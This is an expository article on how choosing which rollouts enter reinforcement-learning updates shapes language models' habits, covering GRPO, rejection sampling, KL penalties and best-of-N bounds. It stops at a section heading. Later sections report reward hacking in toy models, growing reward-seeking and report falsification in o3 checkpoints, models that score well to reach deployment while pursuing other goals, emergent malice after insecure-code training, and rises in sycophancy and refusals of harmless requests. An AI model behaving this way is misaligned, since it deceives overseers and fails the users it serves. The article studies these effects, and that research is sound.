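# Trajectory selection in reinforcement learning for language models, and how it shapes the dispositions they learn

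## How a language model is trained on its own attempts

A large language model is a neural network that, given some text, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To produce an answer, software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. Developers first train the model to predict human-written text. Later, in reinforcement learning, they have it attempt tasks, score the attempts, and adjust the network to make high-scoring attempts more probable. Trajectory selection determines which attempts influence these adjustments, and how much.

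Training usually scores only the end of an attempt but updates the model on all of it. If an attempt that reaches the right answer is also long, heavily hedged, or half in another language, the update makes those features more likely too. A rule for choosing among attempts can therefore change a model's habits as well as its accuracy.

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes the model as a *policy*, a probability distribution over what to write given the text so far. Each token is an action, and the complete response is a trajectory, or *rollout*. If the model calls tools, the rollout also includes their output. A *reward* is a numerical rating of the rollout. It may come from a second network that imitates human preferences. In mathematics and programming, it more often comes from a program that checks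 the answer or runs a test suite, and is called a *verifiable reward*.

### One training step

Training repeats a loop of generating, evaluating and updating. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model this way. For R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, for a total of 512 rollouts of up to 32,768 tokens each. Two equally weighted rules rewarded correct answers and reasoning placed between designated tags. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

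Generating the attempts, or rollouts, usually takes most of the time in a training step. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) cite measurements that put rollouts at roughly 70% to over 90% of the time per step, and they measured 49% and 58% on their own workloads. This is largely why much of the research on selection aims to save computation, and so reports accuracy and hours but seldom the habits the model learns.

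The update itself rests on the policy gradient. The aim is to raise the average reward, but an answer checker gives no slope to climb: it returns right or wrong. The way round this is an identity from calculus, that the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses it to derive the standard expression:

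∇J = E[ Σₜ Aₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here J is the average reward, E an average over rollouts, aₜ the token at position t, sₜ the text before it, and π the probability that the policy gives that token. Moving the network's weights along the gradient ∇ log π makes the token more probable. The *advantage*, Aₜ, is the reward minus some baseline. It scales this change, and a negative value reverses the direction. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the chosen token leaves the expected gradient unchanged and makes the estimate less noisy.

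Older methods trained a second large network to supply the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops that network and compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 2 of the 8 rollouts in a group are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets 0.75 / 0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or −0.58. The eight values sum to zero, as they must in any group. The standard deviation here uses a divisor of 8; software that uses 7 gives +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on an alternative loss function, points out that the estimate depends on this convention.

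With right-or-wrong rewards the formula reduces to √(wrong/right) for a correct rollout and −√(right/wrong) for a wrong one, so the split within the group fixes everything:

| Correct out of 8 | Each correct rollout | Each wrong rollout | Sum of absolute advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 5.29 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 6.93 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 6.93 |
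| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 5.29 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

A rare success gets the most weight per rollout, but an evenly split group gets the most weight as a whole. Dividing by the standard deviation has critics. Lambert notes that it inflates the advantages on prompts where nearly all the answers agree, but that removing it weakens the signal from hard problems that only one or two rollouts solve.

In the first and last rows of the table, every rollout earns the same reward. Each reward then equals the mean, so the numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt's rewards. *ExTra* (2026), a paper on exploration in this kind of training, proves that the reward-driven gradient vanishes in this case and only a separate penalty on drift, if there is one, still acts. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, and the rollouts are independent, all G rollouts in a group earn the same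 reward with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. At G = 8 that is under 1% for p = 0.5. Gholipour and colleagues give 43% for p = 0.9 and 66% for p = 0.95. This effect selects among prompts automatically, and *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the result as a natural curriculum, because learning concentrates on prompts at the edge of the model's ability.

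The formula does not take into account how a rollout reached its answer. If one of the two correct rollouts reasoned soundly and the other guessed, both would get +1.73. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, argue that this pushes models toward guessing, especially on multiple-choice questions. When they gave every correct rollout the same weight regardless of the make-up of its group, a model with half a billion parameters averaged 36.61% over eight mathematics benchmarks, against 34.24% with ordinary GRPO, although it did worse on one of them, MATH-500 (53.60% against 56.60%). The effect on behaviour is harder to establish than the equal treatment of guesses, because a gain in average accuracy cannot by itself show that a model guesses less.

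### What the update does to individual tokens

Under GRPO with a single reward per rollout, every token in the rollout receives the same advantage. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) derives the effect at a single position, using a simplified loss with rewards of +1 and −1. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the model samples the first and the rollout is correct, the update raises that token's logit (the raw number behind its probability) in proportion to 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, and lowers the other two in proportion to 0.15 and 0.10. If the model samples the third and the rollout is wrong, the update lowers that token's logit in proportion to 0.16 and raises the other two in proportion to 0.10 and 0.06. Rewarding a success therefore lowers the logit of every alternative, including any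 that would also have worked. Punishing a failure moves probability to the alternatives, mostly to those the model already favoured.

Neither calculation distinguishes the tokens that produced the result from the other tokens in the rollout. Training therefore makes filler phrases in a correct rollout more likely along with its key step, and good steps in a wrong rollout less likely along with the mistake. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) shows two rollouts that GRPO penalised, one nearly correct and the other with a correct answer in the wrong format.

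DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 batches, updating the model after each one. By the later batches, the model differed from the version that had generated the rollouts, which made them slightly *off-policy*. GRPO compensates by multiplying each advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. It also clips that ratio, so that a token stops contributing to the update once its probability has moved far enough in the intended direction.

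### Fine-tuning on selected rollouts

The other route doesn't use advantages. Developers sample several rollouts per prompt, keep those that pass a test, and train the model to predict the kept text token by token, just as they would with human-written examples. This is supervised fine-tuning on selected rollouts, and the sampling and filtering together are called rejection sampling. *DeepSeekMath* expresses both routes in one formula, which multiplies each token's gradient by a coefficient. In the group of eight, GRPO's coefficient is +1.73 for the two correct rollouts and −0.58 for the six wrong ones. Fine-tuning on the correct rollouts uses 1 and 0 instead, so the wrong attempts don't affect the update.

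The two routes are closely related in theory. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes the filtered version as supervised fine-tuning with rewards as weights, and observes that leaving out the negative examples keeps training stable because the objective then has an upper bound. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves that, with right-or-wrong rewards, fine-tuning on correct samples maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective. The proof writes the average reward in terms of u, the new policy's probability for a sample divided by that of the model that produced it, then applies the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u. Equality holds only at u = 1, so the bound loosens as the model moves away from the one that generated its data. An experiment in *DeepSeekMath* with a 1.3-billion-parameter model is consistent with this. Fine-tuning on correct rollouts from the original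 model and on fresh ones from the current model gave similar results early on, but the fresh ones gave better results later, and GRPO did better than both.

Large training runs combine these routes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes how DeepSeek-R1 alternated between them. One fine-tuning stage used about 800,000 samples, a mix of selected rollouts and data from non-reasoning tasks.

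Training a model only on its successes can make its solutions less varied, which ordinary accuracy doesn't show. Evaluators usually detect this with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. They draw n attempts at a problem, count the c correct ones, compute 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and average the results over problems. With 2 correct out of 8, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%. At small k, the measure shows how reliable a single attempt is, and at large k, how varied the model's workable solutions are. Zhu and colleagues changed this diversity in a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model solely by choosing which of its rollouts entered the update. Training only on correct rollouts improved pass@1, but beyond k = 8 the model scored below the untrained model. Training only on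 wrong rollouts also raised pass@1, and kept pass@256 level with the untrained model or better.

### The penalty on drift

Many recipes add a term that holds the model near its starting point. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL = E[ log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) ]

The average is over responses y that the model in training writes to prompts x. The reference π_ref is a frozen copy, most often of the model before reinforcement learning. Developers multiply the divergence by a coefficient and subtract the result from the objective, which penalizes the model for favouring text that has low probability under the reference. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04. DeepSeek-R1 used 0.001 and replaced the reference with the current model every 400 steps.

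Developers now often leave out the KL penalty. *AgentMath* (2025), a recipe for mathematical models that use tools, omits it to encourage exploration, and Lambert reports that many adaptations for reasoning do the same. This reduces control over the model's habits. A terse right answer and a rambling one earn the same reward for correctness. Clipping limits each update but not the sum of many updates, so the KL penalty is the only standard term that resists a gradual shift from terse answers to rambling ones.

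Training on a model's own samples tends to keep the model near where it began, because it was already fairly likely to write those samples. Lambert recounts experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the loss of skill on old tasks correlated closely with the KL divergence from the original model (R² = 0.96), and in which the use of the model's own samples explained the smaller losses under reinforcement learning. Those experiments concern forgotten skills, and the correlation is little evidence about tone, length or hedging, which could still shift a good deal within a small divergence.

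### Where selection enters

In this loop, developers can choose which prompts to use, which rollouts to keep, how much weight to give each one, and which old ones to reuse.

Selection begins with the choice of prompts. A common method, dynamic sampling, draws extra prompts and discards every group of attempts that all received the same reward, until the batch is full. Other methods predict which prompts will give mixed results and skip the rest before generating any attempts. Gholipour and colleagues point out that if a rule retains prompt x with weight w(x), training follows a distribution proportional to w(x)·d(x) instead of the original distribution d(x). If a prompt is permanently removed from the pool, a later decline in the model's performance on it can also go unnoticed, because the model is no longer tested on it.

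Developers can also generate many rollouts and keep only some for the update. A method called PODS keeps the subset whose rewards vary most. If it kept four rollouts from the group of eight, it would keep the two correct ones and any two of the wrong ones. If the software then recomputed the advantages within those four, they would be +1 and −1 instead of +1.73 and −0.58, so choosing which rollouts to keep often also changes how much weight each one gets. The six wrong rollouts have the same reward, so the software must use some other criterion to choose two of them, even if it chooses at random.

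Weighting covers the advantage formula, including the contested division by the standard deviation, and any bonus or discount for other properties of a rollout. Reuse means storing past rollouts or problems and training on them again. *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* reports that a well-designed store can drastically cut the computation spent on generation without harming the final model. The stored rollouts come from older versions of the model, so training on them also brings back those versions' habits.

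Studies of such methods commonly show that accuracy held steady or rose. Gholipour and colleagues caution that this is evidence that the methods are useful in the conditions tested, but does not guarantee that training still optimises the original objective. The same caution applies even more to behaviour that accuracy does not measure.

### Dispositions and how to measure them

A *disposition* is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many prompts, such as answering briefly, hedging, or exploiting a flawed test. The word implies nothing about intentions or inner life. *Narrative Landscape* (2026), a study of how models make choices in storytelling, treats dispositions as regularities that an observer can find by sampling repeatedly. Dispositions are also distinct from abilities, since a model may be able to write a two-line answer but almost never do so. *Capabilities Ain't All You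 Need* (2026) therefore measures propensities on their own scale, with a standard error for each.

The basic measurement is how often a model shows a particular behaviour. An evaluator chooses the behaviour and a criterion for recognising it, collects prompts that were not used in training, samples several responses to each, and calculates the share that show the behaviour. If 80 of 400 responses exploit a flawed test, the rate is 20%, with a standard error of 2 percentage points if the responses are independent. Responses to the same prompt are rarely independent, so the true uncertainty is usually larger. To attribute the rate to a selection rule, the evaluator also has to compare two models that have the same starting point, prompts and amount of training, and differ only in the selection rule.

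Asking a model about itself is a poor substitute for observing how it behaves. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found a considerable gap between the values models report on questionnaires and how they act. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) goes further and questions the profiles that researchers derive from tests designed for people.

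A correctness reward can leave much of a model's behavior unspecified. Apart from the required tags, DeepSeek's reward for R1-Zero did not depend on length, word choice or language. Yet the model's responses grew steadily longer, its use of "wait" while checking its work rose suddenly, and its reasoning sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek measured the growth in length on the training questions, not on held-out prompts. Part of the growth came as a jump at step 8,200, when the developers doubled the maximum length of a rollout. A single run cannot separate the effect of the reward from that of the length limit or the weighting formula. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek countered the language mixing with an extra reward equal to the share of words in the target language. The reasoning became easier to read, but performance fell slightly.

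## Why choosing among equally correct attempts changes behaviour

Suppose a model writes a hundred correct solutions to a programming problem, and its developers keep twenty of them for training. Correctness gives no reason to prefer one set of twenty to another, but the solutions still differ in length, tone, number of comments and whether they admit doubt. If the twenty they keep are shorter than the other eighty, the model learns to write shorter solutions.

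### Selection as reweighting

Let p(y) be the probability that the model writes rollout y for a given prompt, and k(y) the probability that the selection rule keeps it. The kept rollouts then follow a new distribution:

q(y) = p(y) · k(y) / E[k]

E[k] is the average of k over the model's own rollouts, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. Fine-tuning on the kept rollouts moves the model toward q, because a body of text has the highest average log-probability under the distribution that produced it. With enough capacity and enough samples, the model would reproduce q exactly. In rejection sampling, k is 0 for wrong rollouts. If k is 1 for every correct rollout, the correct ones keep their old proportions relative to each other, but any further criterion changes those proportions.

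Now take some attribute a(y) of a rollout, which could be its length, or simply 1 if it hedges and 0 if it does not. Write w = k / E[k] for the selection weight, which averages 1 over the model's rollouts. The attribute's average among the kept rollouts is E[a·w], so the shift is

E[a·w] − E[a] = E[a·w] − E[a]·E[w] = Cov(a, w)

The change in any habit equals its covariance with the selection weight. Evolutionary biologists use the same identity, as part of the Price equation, to describe how natural selection shifts a trait. The identity holds even if the selection rule doesn't measure the habit. For example, if a rule keeps short attempts, and hedged attempts tend to be long, hedging declines. A habit uncorrelated with the weight stays the same on average, though it can drift by chance when few attempts are kept.

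Suppose a habit appears in 20% of correct attempts and doubles an attempt's chance of being kept. The relative chances are 2 with the habit and 1 without it, so the average is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. Attempts with the habit therefore have weight 2/1.2, or 1.67, and the covariance is 0.2 × 1.67 − 0.2 = 0.13. After one round the share is 33%. If the model reproduces the kept attempts exactly and the developers repeat the procedure, the odds double each round, and the share rises from 20% to 33%, 50%, 67% and 80% over four rounds. Accuracy would not reflect this change, since attempts with and without the habit are all correct. Real fine-tuning usually stops short of an exact fit, which slows the increase, and the twofold advantage may change as the habit spreads.

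Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved what happens when such rounds continue indefinitely. They had image generators in mind: a user sees K images, picks one with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward r, and the next model trains on the picks. Each round multiplies an output's probability by a factor that is always less than K. The average of e^r rises each round by at least

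(K − 1)/K · Var(e^r) / e^(r*)

where r* is the highest reward within reach. Progress therefore depends on variety in the rewards, and the process uses that variety up until the variance reaches zero. In the limit, the model produces only top-scoring outputs, in the proportions they had at the start. A habit that makes no difference to the score survives at its original share of the top-scoring outputs. A habit that costs even a little score disappears. The proof assumes a model that can represent any distribution.

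Mixing in data from the original model limits the effect. In the example above, if half of every training set comes from the original model, in which the habit's share is 20%, the share levels off at about 37% instead of approaching 100%. Ferbach and colleagues proved more generally that, with a fixed proportion of original data, the expected reward still rises above its starting value, but the model stays within a bounded KL divergence of the original distribution. In a small image experiment, they also selected outputs by a classifier's confidence and found that repeated retraining amplified the classifier's biases.

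### How hard a rule selects

Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, gives a convenient scale for selection pressure. Rank all possible responses by score, and let u be the fraction that score below a given response. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N draws its density is N·u^(N−1), which is also the factor by which selection multiplies a response's probability. The KL divergence from the original model is the average logarithm of that factor. For the best of N draws, log u averages −1/N, so

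KL = log N + (N − 1) · (−1/N) = log N − (N − 1)/N

At N = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats (the unit of information when logarithms are natural).

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this expression, which researchers had long used as an exact value, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As N grows, the probability of selecting the better output approaches 1, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. They also showed that the formula's error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ if no single response has a probability above δ and no two responses have the same score. Any particular long rollout is very improbable, so the formula works well when the score ranks rollouts without ties.

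A right-or-wrong reward, however, produces many ties, so it behaves like the two-output model. For a problem that the model solves half the time, with N = 16, keeping a correct attempt and breaking ties at random gives a divergence of about 0.69 nats. Breaking ties by length instead gives every attempt its own rank and raises the divergence to about 1.84 nats. The extra 1.14 nats, more than half of the total, come entirely from choosing among correct attempts.

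The table gives the bound for several values of N. It also gives Beirami and colleagues' upper limit of N/(N + 1) on the win rate, which is how often the selected response outscores a fresh one from the original model. The last column gives the worst case for a habit that starts in 20% of responses. If every response with the habit outranks every response without it, the habit's share after one round is 1 − 0.8^N.

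| N | KL bound (nats) | Highest win rate | Share of a 20% habit, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 67% | 36% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 59% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 97% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% | over 99.9% |

Going from 4 to 16 samples nearly triples the divergence and adds at most 14 points of win rate. Variety falls even more steeply. Mroueh's *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds the divergence in the opposite direction at N − 1 − log N, or 12.2 nats at N = 16. This direction averages over the original model's responses, so it gives heavy weight to those that selection has made rare. Identifying which habits changed requires measuring behaviour, because neither figure identifies them.

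### A measurement with matched budgets

Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026) made such a measurement in *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*. They used supervised fine-tuning on a fixed pool of examples, not reinforcement learning, so the model did not write its own training data and no habit could compound from round to round. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of the selection rule in a single round.

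The pool held roughly 300,000 pairs of instructions and responses, covering conversation, mathematics, code and refusals of unsafe requests. Starting from an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, they trained on subsets chosen by different rules. The loss selector kept examples that the current model predicted poorly. The quality selector kept those that an outside judge, reward model or heuristic rated highly, and the diversity selector spread its choices across topics. Random selection served as the control. All runs had the same number of training tokens, the same number of updates and the same settings, and each rule ran with three random seeds. With a budget of 10% of the pool's tokens, they obtained the following results. (The last row is a remedy discussed below.)

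| Selector | Task score | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Average length (tokens) | Sycophancy errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2% | 9.6% | 184 | 24.7% |
| Loss | 70.8 | 76.9% | 11.3% | 202 | 28.5% |
| Quality | 71.6 | 85.1% | 14.4% | 207 | 26.8% |
| Diversity | 69.4 | 82.3% | 10.4% | 189 | 25.4% |
| Attribute-matched | 71.4 | 81.9% | 10.5% | 190 | 25.2% |

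The quality and loss selectors scored within 0.8 points of each other on the task, but differed by 8.2 points on refusing harmful requests and 3.1 points on refusing harmless ones. The loss selector also led to the most sycophancy errors, in which the model agrees with a false premise or a leading opinion. A developer who compared only task scores would have had little reason to prefer either selector, even though the resulting assistants behaved noticeably differently.

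To explain the differences, Zeng and colleagues labelled every example in the pool and computed an enrichment ratio for each attribute. This ratio is the attribute's share among the selected examples divided by its share in the whole pool. It equals the average selection weight of the examples that have the attribute, so a ratio above 1 corresponds to a positive covariance.

| Attribute of the example | Loss | Quality | Diversity | Attribute-matched |
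|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 1.42 | 1.68 | 1.07 | 1.12 |
| Refusal markers | 1.25 | 1.47 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Hedging | 1.18 | 1.09 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| Agreement with the user's premise | 1.31 | 1.22 | 1.06 | 1.04 |

The ratios predict three habits well. Across the four selectors, more long answers in the data went with longer responses, more agreement with premises went with more sycophancy, and more refusal markers went with more refusals of harmless requests. But although the loss selector over-represented refusal markers by 25%, its model refused harmful requests less often than the random control did (76.9% against 81.2%), so the paper's claim that the data mixture predicts the direction of the shift is too strong. This mismatch may arise because the ratio counts refusal markers without separating refusals of harmful requests from refusals of harmless ones.

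The covariance identity describes the training data exactly, but a network may not match its data after only a few gradient steps. Zeng and colleagues derive an approximate version for that case. If two copies of a model each take one small step under different selection rules, the difference in their behaviour is proportional to the difference between the rules' average gradients, multiplied by the behaviour's sensitivity to each parameter. Two rules can produce the same task loss while their gradients differ in a direction that affects refusals.

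The paper's summary statistic is less useful than the raw rates. It is supposed to divide each behavioural shift by that measure's standard deviation across random seeds, then take the square root of the sum of the eight squared results, so no single result can exceed the total. The loss selector scores 0.42 and shifts harmful-request refusals by 4.3 points, which would require a standard deviation above 10 points. The quality selector's refusals of harmless requests would require one above 13 points, on a rate of 9.6%. If the seeds did vary that much, all the shifts would lie within the noise. More likely, the published scores do not follow the stated definition. The raw rates don't depend on that definition, but only the task score has an error margin, and three seeds is a small sample.

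The same problem affects the budget sweep, which measures behaviour only through this score. As the budget rose from 1% to 25% of the pool, the score fell from 0.57 to 0.29 for the loss selector and from 0.52 to 0.25 for the quality selector. This decline is consistent with the arithmetic: if no example repeats, a rule that keeps 1% of the pool can raise an example's weight up to a hundredfold, but a rule that keeps 25% can raise it at most fourfold. The quality selector's lead over random selection in task score also shrank, from 4.6 points to 2.1.

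The remedy still favours examples with high quality scores, but subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the average attributes of the selected set and those of the whole pool. The software adds examples one at a time, and when an attribute becomes too common, further examples that have it score lower. This version lost only 0.2 points of task score compared with plain quality selection, and brought refusals, length and sycophancy close to the random control. Balancing topics alone reduced the measured drift in verbosity only from 12.3 to 10.8, while balancing style reduced it to 4.4 and balancing everything reduced it to 3.1. The method balances only labelled attributes, and it preserves the pool's mixture whether or not that mixture is desirable.

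### How early habits lock in

In reinforcement learning the model generates the next batch of data itself, so an early shift in its habits changes what later selection has to work with. The research group Geodesic published simple models of this process in 2026. The policy chooses among three actions. Each action i has a parameter θᵢ, and its probability πᵢ is proportional to the exponential of that parameter. Following the policy gradient changes each parameter by

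Δθᵢ = η · πᵢ · (rᵢ − r̄)

where η is the learning rate, rᵢ the action's reward and r̄ the current average reward. The update is proportional to the advantage and also to how often the policy already takes the action.

Suppose a model solves a task in a terse style 30% of the time and in a chatty style 20% of the time, and fails otherwise. Both styles earn a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, so the mean reward r̄ is 0.5 and both styles have an advantage of 0.5. The terse style's parameter grows by 0.15η and the chatty style's by 0.10η. With η = 1, the ratio between the two styles' probabilities rises from 1.50 to 1.58 in one step. Geodesic proves that, under continuous updates, this ratio keeps rising as long as the policy sometimes fails. Exact reweighting would keep it at 1.50. Under gradient updates, even a rule that treats two styles identically can therefore favour the one that was more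 common at the start.

Chance can also decide which style becomes more common. Geodesic ran simulations in which two equally good actions started out equally likely, and estimated the gradient from a limited number of samples at each step, as real training does. Some runs ended with one action dominant and some with the other. The runs differed less with larger batches and a lower learning rate. Two training runs with the same starting model and the same selection rule could therefore end with different habits, which is a reason to distrust comparisons of selection rules based on one run of each.

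In another of these models, which covers reward hacking, an honest attempt succeeds 80% of the time and exploiting the test always works, so their average rewards are 0.8 and 1. If the policy is honest 30% of the time, hacks 10% of the time and otherwise fails, its average reward is 0.34. The honest parameter then grows by 0.138η and the hacking one by 0.066η, so honest attempts become more common relative to hacks, even though their average reward is lower. Once failures have disappeared and the policy is 90% honest, its average reward is 0.82. Honest attempts now score slightly below that average, so the updates favour hacking. In this model, a good starting point delays hacking, but enough training always leads to it. With sampled updates, a few early hacks can make this happen sooner.

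Geodesic then applies the same mathematics to differences that don't affect the reward. Suppose a model can complete its training tasks using either of two internal patterns, which lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Both patterns earn the same reward, so whichever was stronger at the start comes to dominate. In the simulations, runs that started with different mixtures of the two patterns had identical training curves but behaved differently on new tasks.

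Barzdukas and colleagues produced this effect in a language model in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026). They fine-tuned the model with a mixture of conditional policies. In one version, the model under one policy said it had a 2026 cutoff and answered questions tagged 2026, while under another it said it had a 2025 cutoff and refused them. In another version, the policies were named Alice and Bob, and two sets contained the same questions under different tags. When they ran reinforcement learning on one set, accuracy rose on that set and fell to 0% on the other. The model still had the knowledge to answer the second set, since the questions were identical, but training had raised the probability of one policy to nearly 1 and cut the other's to nearly 0.

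That experiment measured a change in disposition, but in a model built to have two cleanly separated policies. Geodesic warns that its models do not prove that the same effects occur in ordinary language models. The mathematics depends on each action having its own parameter, whereas almost everything in a real network shares parameters. However, measurements show that GRPO favours answers that were already likely, which is consistent with these effects.

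### What reinforcement strengthens

In the calculations so far, a habit is something visible in a rollout. Researchers disagree about what training changes inside the model, and their answers lead to different predictions about how it will behave on unfamiliar tasks.

In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reward shapes a system's internal processes and does not, in general, become its goal. This contradicts a traditional view that reinforcement learning produces systems that try to obtain reward. In Turner's example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The button press triggers an update, which strengthens whatever led the robot to recognise and pick up rubbish. The robot was not reasoning about the button at the time, so the update does not strengthen any thoughts about it.

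Training selects for high reward, but Turner argues that this does not especially favour systems that want reward, because it selects equally for everything that accompanies reward. If the robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, then selecting for reward selects equally for reaching red objects. In the terms used above, all these tendencies have the same covariance with the selection weight. Turner originally also claimed that reward reinforces the computations that preceded it, but withdrew that claim in a November 2022 correction because it is not true in general. The revised claim is that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations.

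Sam Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) restates the idea in terms of selection. Training software computes the reward after an attempt ends and uses it to alter the network, which never receives the reward. Ringer compares this to breeding from the dogs that sit on command, rather than giving a dog biscuits for sitting. He applies it to CoinRun, a video game in which researchers trained an agent to reach a coin, always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right, because rewarding it for reaching the coin had selected equally for "move toward the coin" and "move right". The breeding comparison is limited because gradient descent alters one network in small steps, so it can't reach a high-scoring policy if every path to that policy passes through much worse ones.

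*When is reward ever the optimization target?* records an objection to Turner's conclusion from the writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner's essay is explicitly about policy-gradient methods, and Turner concedes not having analysed systems that begin as pretrained language models. This gap matters because pretraining includes text about rewards and graders, so reasoning about them can occur in early rollouts, where reinforcement learning can strengthen it.

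In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model. They made two copies of each checkpoint and fine-tuned each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, graders rewarded list comprehensions, a compact Python construction, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred ordinary loops. The other set reversed these preferences. They then counted how often each copy used list comprehensions. The difference between the copies shows how much the model's code depends on its information about the grader.

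This dependence tended to grow between early and late checkpoints, while comparisons between authorities other than the grader stayed near zero. In tests where a model could finish its task only by breaking a promise or falsifying a report, the late checkpoint's honesty also depended much more on the documents' description of grading. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues measured a change in disposition during training, but they did not vary the selection rule, so they can't tell which feature of training caused it. Their definition also covers models that satisfy the grader as a means to some other end. It is therefore weaker than Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, a system that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

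*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) gives a way to compare these positions. In this model, an internal pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. A pattern that pursues reward could do as well as one that pursues some distant goal and scores well in order to reach deployment, or as a patchwork of narrow habits, such as hardcoding the answers to tests. If they all produce the same rollouts, no selection rule based only on behaviour can distinguish them. The outcome then depends on which patterns were likely to begin with, because of pretraining or a bias toward simple or fast computations. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that these patterns could lead to very different behaviour after deployment. It also concedes that the model leaves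 out the effect of an AI system's own reflection, which might matter most.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) emphasise pretraining in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a language model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, by learning to predict human text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, training on a response makes the model more like the sort of character who would have written it. This predicts changes in traits that appear in none of the training data, which the covariance formula cannot predict. For example, training a model to write insecure code for simple tasks led it to express a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. A character who slips vulnerabilities into someone's code is more likely to be malicious in other ways.

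The best evidence for this account comes from a variation on that experiment in which researchers kept the insecure code but changed the prompts to ask for it explicitly. The model did not become broadly misaligned. The responses were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from what they implied in context. By inference, preferring blunt answers among correct ones could also strengthen other traits of blunt characters, but these experiments trained on fixed examples and did not compare selection rules. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation space* extends the idea to reinforcement learning. It argues that training strengthens the features that sustain a persona during a rollout as well as the text itself, so training on two identical answers could have different effects. Experiments that use perfect labels to remove every hacking attempt are directly relevant to this claim.

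Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour personas explain. Networks that started from random weights have reached superhuman level at chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, with no human examples and so no characters to select. The longer a language model is trained with reinforcement learning, the more the training could create that was not there before. Developers greatly increased post-training during 2025, and the researchers' impression is that their account predicted behaviour no worse afterwards. They find it plausible that this will continue, but also that it won't.

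## Keeping correct attempts and discarding the rest

The most common selection criterion for reasoning models is a correct final answer. Developers use it to build fine-tuning sets from a model's correct attempts, and they use variants of it during reinforcement learning to decide which attempts enter each update.

### Rejection sampling and its origins

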